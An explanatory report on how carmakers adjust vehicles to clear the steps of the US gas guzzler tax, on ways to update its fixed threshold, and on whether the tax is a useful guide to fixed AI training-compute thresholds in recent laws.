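Congress could instead have charged a flat $1.20, roughly the schedule's average, for each gallon beyond what a 22.5 mpg car burns. That tax would be about $4,410 at 14.5 mpg and $4,500 at 14.4, a difference of $86 instead of the $900 under the present schedule. It would also reward improvements between the steps, which the present schedule doesn't.

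### How to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon

By the time a carmaker knows a car's rating to the nearest tenth, it is usually too late to redesign the engine or the body. Sallee and Slemrod list smaller changes that it can still make in response to early test results:

- replace some parts with lighter ones
- reprogram the car to run in a different gear at certain speeds
- use low-friction lubricants or different tires
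- add a spoiler or side skirts, reshape the air dam below the front bumper, or cover parts of the underside with panels that smooth the airflow

One example is the "skip shift" in some cars with manual transmissions. At certain speeds, it forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth, so the engine turns more slowly and uses less fuel. Sallee and Slemrod report a popular belief that carmakers install the feature to reduce the gas guzzler tax. Owners can buy kits advertised as disabling it. If a kit works, the car burns the extra fuel but the manufacturer still pays the lower tax.

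A carmaker could also repeat the test and hope for a better result, but it has to report all valid tests and average them. It could also build more of the lighter versions of a model type, which raises the average rating for the whole type. Sallee and Slemrod think this is probably expensive, because the company would have to change what it sells.

Carmakers rarely discuss this in public. Slemrod told R&D World, a trade publication, that EPA officials and people who had worked for automakers confirmed that companies modify cars in this way, which is legal. In 2009, however, Nissan said it would alter certain models to qualify for the government's "cash for clunkers" rebates.

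In *The Taxation of Fuel Economy*, Sallee (2010) calls these late changes a form of gaming, his term for improving a vehicle's tax treatment with little or no effect on the fuel it burns. Most of the changes save some fuel, since a lighter car uses less on the road as well as in the laboratory. But going from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg cuts the tax by 17 percent and fuel use by only 0.7 percent.

### Ratings just above the steps

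Since 1991, every step in the schedule has been at a rating that ends in .5, so a car with a rating ending in .5 can just qualify for a lower tax, while one with a rating ending in .4 just misses it. If carmakers didn't respond to the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common.

Among the 1,221 taxed models on the IRS list from 1991 to 2009, Sallee and Slemrod counted 150 with ratings that ended in .5 and 99 that ended in .4. If the endings were equally likely, the expected number would be 124.5 of each, and the chance of 150 or more at .5 would be about 7 in 10,000. (Some notes and text in the working paper describe .4 as the low-tax side. That is a slip, because the statute gives the lower tax to .5.)

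The result doesn't depend on the choice of two endings, since 295 ratings ended in .5 or .6 and 200 ended in .3 or .4. Sallee and Slemrod also considered whether .5 might be more common because there are more models at higher ratings. The curve they fitted to the overall distribution raised the expected number at .5 by less than one.

#### Which models bunched

Among models within about 0.2 mpg of a step, one with ten times the sales of another was about 10 percentage points more likely to get the lower tax.

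This is what we would expect if companies were adjusting cars on purpose. Much of the cost of a new part or more engineering is the same whether a company sells 50 cars or 5,000. Raising a car from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg saves $45,000 in tax on 50 cars and $4.5 million on 5,000. The few steps where ratings ending in .4 were more common than those ending in .5 involved very expensive cars that sold in tiny numbers. Their makers may also have assumed that buyers wouldn't mind the extra tax.

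Lower taxes could themselves raise sales by making cars cheaper, but buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for this to explain the gap.

Larger savings should cause more bunching, but among taxed cars Sallee and Slemrod found no clear relationship between the size of a step and the amount of bunching. They found one when they included untaxed cars, but it came almost entirely from the $1,000 step at 22.5 mpg. Perhaps the lower steps are too similar in size, or have too few models near them, to show a difference.

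#### Vehicles that owed no tax

Sallee and Slemrod used EPA data for 1999 to 2007 to check whether the test or the rounding, rather than the tax, produces the extra ratings at .5. They calculated tax ratings for cars that were too efficient to owe the tax and for light trucks in the taxed range, which were exempt. Neither group bunched at .5, although both went through the same laboratory tests. Ratings for individual vehicles under CAFE, which has no step at .5, were also spread roughly evenly.

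This comparison is the best evidence in the study. A quirk of the test should affect a 20 mpg SUV as much as a 20 mpg sedan, but the tax gives a carmaker a reason to adjust only the sedan.

#### The step at 22.5 mpg

The IRS list contains only taxed cars, so it can't show how many models were just above 22.5 mpg, where the tax ends. Sallee and Slemrod instead used EPA data from 1998 to 2007 to look at models within 1 mpg of that threshold. They expected 57 percent of these models to be above it, based on the shape of the rest of the distribution, but 82 percent were.

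By those percentages, a little under 60 percent of the models that would have been just below the threshold ended up above it. Sallee and Slemrod give a higher figure, over two-thirds. They estimate that the models that moved made up 3.4 percent of all car models on the market.

Models from 1978, before Congress passed the tax, don't cluster at 22.5 mpg, and nothing about engines makes it a natural stopping point. The early thresholds seem to have had a similar effect. In each year from 1980 to 1983, most of the models that would have been just below the new threshold were gone, although CAFE was also raising fuel economy across the whole distribution.

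Carmakers respond more strongly at 22.5 mpg partly because the tax saving there is larger than at most other steps. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that carmakers may also want to avoid the official label "gas guzzler", regardless of the tax.

#### Rounded numbers on the window sticker

Carmakers also respond to steps that don't affect the tax. The fuel economy label shows whole numbers, so a highway result of 29.49 mpg appears as 29 and a result of 29.50 as 30. Sallee and Slemrod call this a "presentation notch". In data from 1978 to 1983 and 1998 to 2007, they found more label results just above the rounding point than just below it. The pattern was strongest for Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, whose city results were on the favorable side 64 percent of the time.

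They compared this bunching with bunching at the tax steps and estimated that carmakers value one more mpg on the label at $400 to $750 per car. The estimate is rough because it assumes a reliable relationship between tax savings and bunching, and that relationship depends heavily on the single step at 22.5 mpg. Still, the label results show that carmakers are willing to make small adjustments to improve the rating on the label as well as to reduce the tax.

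### The surprise in Canada

American carmakers knew about the gas guzzler steps years in advance, but Canada gave little or no warning before announcing taxes and rebates for new vehicles in March 2007, which also changed in steps. Model year 2007 vehicles already had their ratings, but companies had a few months to adjust many 2008 models, so Sallee and Slemrod could compare the same models before and after the announcement.

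Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Only 46 moved to a different tax or rebate level, but 41 of those moved to a better one. General improvement in fuel economy could explain some of that, so they looked more closely at models that had been within 0.3 liters per 100 kilometers of a better level in 2007. Of those whose fuel economy changed, 26 ended up just past the step and only 3 just short of it.

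The numbers are small, but the timing suggests that carmakers can make these adjustments within months, which supports the idea that they make them late in a car's development. The abstract of the 2012 journal version by Sallee and Slemrod mentions only the gas guzzler tax and the fuel economy labels, so the main argument doesn't appear to depend on Canada.

### Do the steps waste money?

A carmaker gains $200 if it spends $700 on a change that saves $900 in tax. For society, the change is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $700 of harm. Sallee and Slemrod tried to estimate whether the adjustments near the steps meet this condition on average.

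They assumed that Congress had set the average tax correctly, so that one more mpg prevents $800 of harm per car. (The simple average of the eleven steps is $700.) Under a smooth tax, a carmaker would then save $80 for each tenth of an mpg it gained, and would make only the changes that cost less than that. With an $800 step, a carmaker that is one tenth short can spend up to $800 to gain that tenth, which is $8,000 per mpg. If it is two tenths short, it can spend up to $4,000 per mpg. An improvement that doesn't reach a step saves it nothing.

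They summarized the result in a formula:

net benefit = (e − τ/2) × ΔX

- e is the harm that one more mpg prevents, here $800.
- τ is the average tax saving per mpg for the changes that carmakers actually made.
- ΔX is the total improvement in mpg, added up over all the cars.

The formula divides τ by two because carmakers make every change that costs less than the tax it saves. The costs of these changes range from almost nothing to almost as much as the tax saved, so the average cost is about half the saving.

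Sallee and Slemrod calculated a τ of $4,766 from the amount of bunching on the IRS list. The average cost was therefore about $2,383 per mpg, for a benefit of $800. The net loss averaged $10.50 per car across all taxed cars, including the many that carmakers didn't adjust. A smooth tax would have produced a net gain of $2.70. Slemrod reports similar figures from the journal version, with a τ of $4,720 and a loss five times as large as the gain from a smooth tax.

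The loss doesn't depend much on the $800 figure. At 15 mpg, one more mpg saves 625 gallons over 150,000 miles. Even if each gallon causes $2.20 of climate damage, the higher of the two official estimates in today's prices, the benefit is $1,375, well below $2,383.

Sallee and Slemrod's assumption about car buyers matters more. They assumed that carmakers had already made every improvement buyers would pay for, and that buyers valued fuel savings correctly. If buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs, as some studies suggest, then each adjustment also saves owners money that the calculation leaves out. At $2.50 a gallon, those 625 gallons cost more than $1,500, so if buyers undervalue fuel savings enough, the omitted savings could offset much of the loss.

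The total loss among taxed cars is small. If about 86,000 cars owed the tax in 2008, a loss of $10.50 per car is roughly $900,000, compared with $172 million in tax revenue. But this calculation leaves out the untaxed cars that carmakers moved just above 22.5 mpg. Bunching was heaviest there, and a carmaker could save tax at a rate of $10,000 per mpg on the last tenth of an mpg, so the full cost of the steps was probably several times higher.

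### The case for steps

Steps are common in law, even where a gradual scale would work. The law professors Edward Fox and Jacob Goldin observe that sharp lines dominate tax law, especially when a classification depends on something other than income (abstract reproduced in Caron, 2019).

The usual defense of a stepped schedule is that looking up a rating in a table of twelve rows is simpler than calculating the tax with a formula. This is a weak argument for the gas guzzler tax, because the manufacturer already uses a more complicated formula to calculate the rating, and one more line on the tax form would add little work. Slemrod also points out that Germany's income tax has had continuously rising rates over certain ranges of income since 2004.

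Steps can also limit disputes. Slemrod compares them to letter grades. If students get a mark out of 100, all of them have a reason to argue for another point. With letter grades, only those near a boundary do, though they argue harder. Likewise, a carmaker has little reason to fight over 0.1 mpg if its car is in the middle of a tax band, so the government has fewer ratings to check closely.

Making the tax visible is a better reason for the threshold at 22.5 mpg than for the ten steps below it, because buyers can easily understand that a car either is or isn't a gas guzzler. A smooth tax that began at a few dollars would make that distinction less obvious and might embarrass fewer manufacturers. But Slemrod says there is little evidence on whether people notice steps more than smooth rates, so this argument is mostly a plausible guess.

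By contrast, economists Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen found in 1985 simulations that a subsidy with a single notch sometimes produced more extra charitable giving for each dollar of cost than a constant subsidy. If a government adds 20 cents to every dollar donated, it spends a lot on gifts that people would have made anyway. If it instead pays a fixed bonus for gifts above $1,000, someone who would have given $800 might give more, and the government pays nothing to people who still give less than $1,000. It wastes some money on people who would have given over $1,000 anyway, so the better choice depends on how many donors of each kind there are.

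That argument doesn't fit the gas guzzler tax well. The tax raises revenue, so there is no subsidy to save money on. Blinder and Rosen's notch also has to be placed where it will influence the people most likely to respond, but the steps in the tax are evenly spaced, 1 mpg apart. Sallee and Slemrod think most notches in policy are rough approximations of a smooth schedule, and the even spacing suggests that this is true of the gas guzzler tax.

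### What bunching shows about an old threshold

The 22.5 mpg threshold still influenced carmakers long after Congress chose it. Models cluster just above it in EPA data that run to 2007, twenty-one years after the threshold took effect and almost thirty after Congress passed it. Despite inflation, $1,000 per car was still enough to justify some engineering. The study ends in 2009, so it can't show whether carmakers respond as strongly today.

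Bunching is little help in studying larger decisions, such as whether to design a vehicle as an SUV from the start, so Sallee and Slemrod looked at the market share of vehicles rated from 20 to 22.5 mpg. The market share of cars in that range dropped sharply around 1985, when the tax first applied to them, while that of trucks jumped. Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. The tax may well have contributed, but CAFE encouraged the same choice, and the first minivans arrived at about that time.

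Bunching also gives no information about cars far above the threshold, where carmakers have no tax to avoid. Suppose 80 of the 100 models near the threshold are just above it. If only 10 models are near it twenty years later and 8 are just above, the rate of bunching is the same, but the threshold influences a tenth as many models.

In 2006, when the bunching at 22.5 mpg was strong, the tax applied to 6.2 percent of the vehicle configurations that EPA rated separately, but those configurations had only 0.7 percent of the market, according to Sallee.

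## Ways to keep a threshold current

Congress could have kept updating the gas guzzler threshold after 1986 in at least five ways. They differ mainly in who sets the threshold and how early carmakers can learn it. Early notice matters because carmakers decide a car's weight and engine years before it goes on sale.

| Design | Who decides | When a carmaker knows the number |
|---|---|---|
| Longer timetable in the statute | Congress, once | Years ahead, until the timetable ends |
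| Index to the average new vehicle | Congress picks the average, and the market then moves it | Only by forecasting, unless the law uses older data |
| Fixed yearly increase | Congress, once | Indefinitely |
| Agency power to amend | EPA or the Treasury | When the agency finishes each rule and any lawsuits end |
| Review or expiry date | A later Congress | Up to that date |

A threshold indexed to the average new car's fuel economy is a useful baseline for comparing the other designs, because it would have stayed as strict as it was in 1986.

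### Indexing to the average

In model year 1986, the threshold was 22.5 mpg, or 80.6 percent of the 27.9 mpg that the average new car got in the laboratory. Indexing the threshold to the average would keep it at that percentage. In 2004, when the average new car got 28.9 mpg, the indexed threshold would have been 23.3 mpg, less than 1 mpg higher than in 1986.

The result for 2024 is much higher but only an estimate, because EPA's current average for cars includes vehicles that the tax exempts. EPA's figures imply a laboratory average of around 34 mpg for all new vehicles other than electric cars and plug-in hybrids. In 2004 cars got about 1.4 times the mpg of light trucks. If that is still true, and cars make up between 23 and 40 percent of sales (depending on the source), the average car gets 42 to 44 mpg. The lower figure is safer, since many of today's light trucks are fairly efficient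 crossovers. With an average of 42 mpg, the indexed threshold would be about 34 mpg.

Applying the same 0.806 to cars and trucks together gives only about 27 mpg for 2024, nearly 7 mpg less. Part of that difference would have existed from the start, because the combined average in 1986 was already lower, at about 25.7 mpg. A careful drafter would have adjusted the ratio so that the index began at 22.5. The last column does this:

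| Model year | Cars alone (mpg) | Cars and trucks, same ratio (mpg) | Cars and trucks, starting at 22.5 (mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| 1987 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| 2004 | 23.3 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 34 | 27 | 30 |

Both combined indexes fall between 1987 and 2004 because the shift to trucks lowered the combined average. *Steering with Prices* (DeCicco and Gordon, 1993) had already put the average for new cars and light trucks at about 25 mpg and described it as flat or declining since 1988. Under the index in the last column, a car rated at 22 mpg would have owed the tax in 1987 but not in 2004, because SUV purchases had lowered the threshold.

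Congress could prevent this with a rule that the threshold never goes down, or it could index the threshold to the average for cars alone. The car average, however, depends on which vehicles count as cars. When NHTSA moves crossovers into the car class in 2030, that average will probably fall, and the threshold would fall with it even though no vehicle had changed. Reclassifying vehicles doesn't affect the combined average.

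A threshold tied to average fuel economy also depends on whether the average includes electric cars. Including them and plug-in hybrids raises the combined average for 2024 from about 34 to 36.6 mpg, which would add around 2 mpg to the threshold. A gasoline car could then become taxable because more people were buying electric cars. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the tax is meant to compare gasoline cars with each other or with all cars on sale.

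An index also works only as long as someone keeps publishing the series. Canada recently faced a similar problem with its emissions rules, which incorporate parts of the American rules by reference. After EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, Canada proposed in August 2026 to freeze those references as they stood before the repeal, according to Mondaq's *Changing Lanes* (2026). Without the freeze, some Canadian requirements could have disappeared or become unworkable. Section 4064 avoids this risk in its definition of a truck by referring to the rules as they stood on a single day in 1978, which is also why that definition is so old.

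For carmakers, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the 2024 average when designing a 2024 car. The law could use the average from four or five years earlier, so that companies would know it before making expensive decisions. The threshold would then lag behind the fleet, but that lag is minor compared with forty years. Older data are also more reliable. EPA's estimate of the combined average for 2006 rose by 0.7 mpg once the agency had actual sales data, enough to move the indexed threshold by more than half a tax band.

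### Timetables and fixed yearly increases

The original timetable raised the threshold by an average of 1.25 mpg a year. If Congress had extended it at that pace, the threshold would have reached 28.75 mpg in model year 1991, when the average new car got 28.0. Within five years, a tax meant for unusually inefficient cars would have applied to the average car. Congress would almost certainly have intervened before then.

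A more cautious Congress could have chosen a steady increase of 1 percent a year instead. The threshold would then have reached 32.8 mpg in 2024, close to the 34 mpg from the index. But in 2004 it would have been 26.9 mpg, or 93 percent of the average new car's fuel economy, so the tax would have applied to many ordinary models. The average car improved by about 0.2 percent a year from 1986 to 2004 and by roughly 2 percent a year after that. No single rate fits both periods, and nobody in 1986 could have known when the pace would change.

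Both designs help carmakers plan as long as carmakers believe the schedule will hold. Canada's sales mandate for zero-emission vehicles shows how quickly that belief can weaken. In 2023 the government introduced a timetable that required these vehicles to make up 20 percent of those offered for sale in model year 2026, 60 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035. Their share of sales then fell from about 14 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025. Mondaq reports that the government proposed to repeal the timetable in August 2026, during the first model year it covered. Companies that had already invested to meet the 2030 requirement may therefore have planned for one that will never apply.

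### Letting an agency change the number

Congress could tell EPA or the Treasury to keep the threshold near 80 percent of the average new car's fuel economy and let the agency work out the details. The agency could correct for changes in the truck class, decide how to treat plug-in hybrids, and leave the threshold alone when fuel economy stalls. In this example, it would have had little reason to change the threshold until about 2004, and then would have had to raise it by more than 10 mpg in twenty years.

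The drawback is that an agency's priorities change with the administration. NHTSA has this kind of discretion over CAFE, and it used it in 2026 to relax the Biden-era standards. A carmaker would have to guess who will win the next two elections as well as how the courts will rule. Congress could limit the swings by setting a range that the agency may not leave. (Some AI laws also let regulators amend their compute thresholds.)

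Delegating the power to set a tax raises a constitutional question, since the Constitution gives that power to Congress. The Supreme Court has been fairly permissive. In 1928 it upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs. In 1989 it declined to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other delegated powers. In 2025, with three justices dissenting, it upheld charges on telecommunications companies whose rate the Federal Communications Commission sets. A power to move the guzzler threshold according to a clear principle would probably survive a challenge, though opponents would have a reason to sue. An index written into the statute is safer, because Congress chooses the formula and the agency only calculates the result.

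A legislature that can act quickly has less need to delegate. In November 2026 Canada's finance minister announced that the country's luxury tax on electric cars would start at $150,000 instead of $100,000, "to reflect today's vehicle market", as quoted in Global News' *More electric vehicles exempt from luxury tax, Ottawa says* (2026). The tax had been in force for only four years. Western Standard's *Ottawa offers luxury tax relief to Canada's 349 hydrogen cars* (2026) notes that the change was to apply from November 13, subject to later approval by Parliament. The tax on a $125,000 electric car would fall from $5,000 to zero, while a gasoline car at the same price would still be taxed $5,000.

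Canadian governments can usually count on Parliament to pass their tax measures, so they can announce a new threshold and legislate afterwards. An American administration can't count on Congress to do the same. Canada also updated the threshold only for the vehicles the government wanted to promote, leaving the old one in place for the rest.

### Expiry dates, and Canada's levy

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the threshold, because the tax ends if they do nothing. A review date without an expiry is weaker, since Congress can ignore the resulting report.

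Canada tried both approaches in one program. In March 2007 it introduced a tax on inefficient vehicles, usually called the green levy, and a rebate for efficient ones. Only the rebate had an end date. Sallee and Slemrod report that it cost $191.2 million and ran until December 31, 2008, when it lapsed on schedule without being updated. The levy continued with its original threshold and amounts.

Canada's levy resembles the gas guzzler tax but covers more kinds of vehicles. Under the Government of Canada's *Excise Tax Act* (1985), it applies to cars, station wagons, SUVs and vans, but not to pickups or vans with ten or more seats. It starts at $1,000 (Canadian) for vehicles that use 13 liters per 100 kilometers (18.1 mpg) and rises by $1,000 for each extra liter, up to $4,000 at 16 liters. Like section 4064, the Act uses results from the two older test cycles even if the published ratings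 come from five.

Canada taxes a wider category of vehicles than the United States, including SUVs, but its threshold is more lenient. An SUV rated at 17 mpg owes $1,000 in Canada and nothing in the United States, while a car rated at 20 mpg owes $1,700 in the United States and nothing in Canada. The lenient threshold offset much of the effect of the wider category. *Making the Federal Excise Tax on Fuel Inefficient Vehicles More Effective* (Samson and Rose-Carswell, 2016), a report for the environmental group Équiterre, found only three SUVs that owed the levy: the Toyota Sequoia, the Nissan Armada and a version of the Jeep Grand Cherokee with a 6.4-liter engine. Most of the other taxed vehicles were luxury and performance cars. The levy on a Lamborghini that cost over $400,000 was $4,000, less than 1 percent of the price.

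Canada's green levy on fuel-inefficient vehicles appears to be still in force. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Current Rates of Excise Taxes*, dated May 2023, lists the same threshold and amounts as in 2007, and the Excise Tax Act still contained them in June 2024. The levy raises little revenue. The agency's *Net excise tax assessed in dollars on fuel-inefficient vehicles (green levy)* gives a combined total of $139.1 million for the levy and a separate tax on car air conditioners in fiscal year 2021–22. The air conditioner tax, a flat $100 per unit, accounts for $132.9 million, which leaves about $6.2 million for the levy, or between about 1,600 and 6,200 vehicles. The actual number of vehicles taxed is higher, perhaps much higher, because these figures exclude tax collected at the border and many luxury cars are imports.

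AutoTrader's *Is it time for a truck tax in Canada* (2022) reports that the Net-Zero Advisory Body, an independent panel that advises the Canadian government on climate policy, recommended extending the levy to pickups, whose exemption is its largest gap. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for lower taxes, publicly opposed the idea, and pickups remain exempt.

An expiry date would also have made the American tax easier to end. Carmakers that dislike the tax now have to persuade Congress to repeal it, but with an expiry date they would only have to prevent a vote on renewal. If the tax had come up for renewal every ten years from 1986, its supporters would have risked losing it in 1996 and 2006 to correct a threshold that was within about 1 mpg of its indexed value.

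A safer version would apply the indexed number automatically if Congress failed to vote by the deadline. Congress could still choose another number, but a missed deadline wouldn't end the tax. Carmakers could also plan on the indexed number unless Congress changed it.

### Feebates and the pivot point

A feebate, the combination of fee and rebate that Carter proposed in 1977, has a number that can go out of date without weakening the incentive to save fuel. This number is the *pivot point*, the fuel economy at which fees end and rebates begin. Greene, Patterson and colleagues (2005), in *Feebates, rebates and gas-guzzler taxes*, use this formula:

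rebate = R × (1 / pivot mpg − 1 / vehicle's mpg)

A negative result is a fee. R is the rate, for example $500 for each hundredth of a gallon per mile, which equals $50,000 for a whole gallon per mile. At that rate, with a pivot of 25 mpg, a 20 mpg car pays $500 and a 40 mpg car receives $750.

Moving the pivot changes every payment by the same amount, so it doesn't change the reward for making a car more efficient. Going from 20 to 25 mpg is worth $500 whether the pivot is 25 or 35 mpg. But under the gas guzzler tax, improving a car already above 22.5 mpg saves nothing.

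An outdated pivot costs the government money. If the pivot stayed at 25 mpg while the average vehicle improved to 34 mpg, the average buyer would receive about $530, which comes to $8.5 billion a year on 16 million sales. The pivot therefore has to rise with the fleet for the system to pay for itself. A government losing billions of dollars has a strong reason to raise it, while nobody has a comparable reason to revisit the gas guzzler tax's threshold of 22.5 mpg.

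France had this problem in 2008, the first year of its feebate. Its designers expected fees to cover the rebates, but the system cost €285 million. Samson and Rose-Carswell, citing a study by D'Haultfœuille and colleagues, attribute the loss to a badly placed pivot and rebates that were too generous. New car sales rose by 13 percent, and total emissions increased even though buyers chose more efficient cars.

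#### What Greene and colleagues estimated

Greene and colleagues modeled how American carmakers and buyers would respond to feebates, rebates and guzzler taxes. They started with 831 vehicle types from model year 2000 and used National Research Council estimates of the cost of improving fuel economy in each vehicle class. In the model, companies add fuel-saving technology when its value to buyers, plus any tax saved or rebate gained, exceeds its cost. The results describe a single year 10 to 15 years in the future, after companies have had time to redesign all their vehicles. Most cases assume that buyers count only the first three years of fuel savings.

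| Policy (rate per 0.01 gallon per mile) | Cars (mpg) | Light trucks (mpg) | All (mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 28.3 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Feebate, $500 | 31.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| Feebate, $1,000 | 35.2 | 29.2 | 32.3 |
| Rebate only, $500 | 28.7 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Guzzler tax, $1,000 | 31.6 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| Guzzler tax, $2,000 | 31.8 | 25.1 | 28.4 |

The feebates in the table have one pivot for cars and another for trucks. A single pivot for all vehicles produced almost the same average fuel economy, 29.0 mpg at the $500 rate, but truck buyers paid $1.6 billion in net fees and car buyers received $1.3 billion in net rebates. About 96 percent of the improvement under the $500 feebate came from better technology and 4 percent from people choosing different vehicles.

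Unlike the real tax, the guzzler taxes in the model cover trucks and begin at 31.1 mpg for cars and 24.9 mpg for trucks, both well above the average for model year 2000. They look surprisingly effective, though doubling the rate added only 0.1 mpg because the lower rate had already led companies to bring nearly every vehicle up to the threshold. The $2,000 rate is roughly that of the actual tax since 1991. The model therefore suggests that Congress could have saved much more fuel by raising the threshold and including trucks than it did by doubling the tax amounts in 1990.

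These estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting mileage. The model holds size and power constant, although carmakers had spent the previous fifteen years using better technology to make vehicles heavier and faster. It also assumes no technical progress, which works in the other direction. The assumption about buyers matters most. If buyers counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life, the average would reach 32.0 mpg with no policy at all. (The journal published a corrigendum in September 2005. The figures above are from the original article.)

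### The case for leaving the number alone

All of these designs would change the threshold, but there are good reasons to leave it at 22.5 mpg. The most practical is that a fixed threshold gives carmakers certainty. They have known the threshold for every model year since 1986 without having to forecast it, and the cars clustered just above it show that companies use that knowledge.

Indexing also raises a concern about democratic control. The present tax affects very few buyers, but an indexed threshold of 34 mpg, which corresponds to a label rating of about 25 or 26, would extend it to some ordinary sedans. The people who buy those cars could reasonably expect Congress to vote on taxing them. Congress would have voted to create the index, but most current members would have had no part in that vote.

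Raising only the threshold would also worsen other parts of the tax. If every band moved up with it, a sedan rated at 30 mpg would owe $2,100 while a pickup rated at 18 mpg still owed nothing. The sedan's tax would equal about $3.60 for each extra gallon it burned over 150,000 miles. That is three times the usual rate under the present schedule, because a difference of 1 mpg saves less fuel in an efficient car. Congress would have to redraw the bands and reconsider the truck exemption at the same time.

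Whether 22.5 mpg is outdated depends on the purpose of the tax. If the tax is meant to charge for the harm that fuel use causes, the average car's fuel economy is irrelevant. A 23 mpg car burns as much gasoline per mile in 2026 as it did in 1986, and only a new estimate of the harm would justify a new threshold. If the tax is meant to push carmakers to keep improving, a fixed threshold stops working once most cars have passed it. Carter's plan and the rising timetable of 1978 fit the second purpose better, but Congress never wrote either purpose into section 4064.

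Greene and colleagues offer some support for the idea that the tax has already achieved its purpose. They infer from their model that it "nearly eliminated" cars designed to get less than 22.5 mpg, apart from expensive luxury and performance cars. That is about right for sales but overstated for the number of car models, since dozens still owed the tax each year. Their simulated threshold was also much higher than the real one, so their results can't establish how much of this the actual tax caused. The argument applies only to cars, because the tax exempts light trucks and so could not have eliminated inefficient ones at any threshold.

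## Does the tax show what will happen to fixed AI compute thresholds?

The gas guzzler tax is a weak guide to how a fixed compute threshold will work over time. Fewer cars were subject to the tax as they became more efficient, but more AI models exceed any fixed threshold because developers use more training compute almost every year. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the capabilities that worried legislators can appear in models below the threshold.

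### What 10^26 operations means

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over and over as it processes data. Training compute counts the arithmetic this takes, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, engineers often estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

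Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and a year to reach 10^26.

### The thresholds now in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* as of July 27, 2026. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

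A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. And it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

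California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The law applies to any developer that has trained or started to train a model above that threshold, according to the National Law Review. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

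California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The department can only advise, and changing the compute threshold requires a new law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same compute threshold and a nearly identical revenue test. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the large ones must also publish safety protocols. The compute threshold is in the statute, so the legislature can change it by passing a bill, as it did with other parts of the definition in 2026.

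A fourth threshold is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update these numbers regularly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before anyone had updated them.

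### The argument by analogy

Someone who sees the gas guzzler tax as a warning for these laws would have to defend five claims:

1. Legislators have written a fixed number into law.
2. The products it regulates are changing.
3. The threshold's coverage therefore drifts away from what legislators intended.
4. The drift weakens the law.
5. Legislators don't repair it.

No published source appears to compare AI compute thresholds with the gas guzzler tax. Heim and Koessler come closest. They compare compute thresholds to the contamination levels that lead EPA to begin a fuller ecological risk assessment, and to the 45 million monthly users at which the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms. Both are screening thresholds, which start an investigation, whereas the gas guzzler tax's threshold determines the tax owed.

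The claim about a fixed number is true of California and New York, but only partly true of the EU, where an agency can amend the number. The claim about changing products is truer of AI than of cars. The average new car's fuel economy rose by about half between 1986 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by half in about three months.

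AI training compute has risen relative to the EU threshold much faster than new cars' fuel economy rose relative to the gas guzzler threshold. In 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. The gas guzzler threshold went from 81 percent of the average new car's fuel economy to roughly 54 percent in almost forty years.

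Growth in training compute isn't perfectly steady. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used less compute in pretraining (the main training run) than its predecessor. If it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

### More models above the line

A legal threshold of 10^23 FLOP, chosen in 2020 to cover only the largest AI models, would have been nearly useless for picking out the leading models by 2023. Only two models had passed that threshold in 2020, but developers released more than 40 above it in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*.

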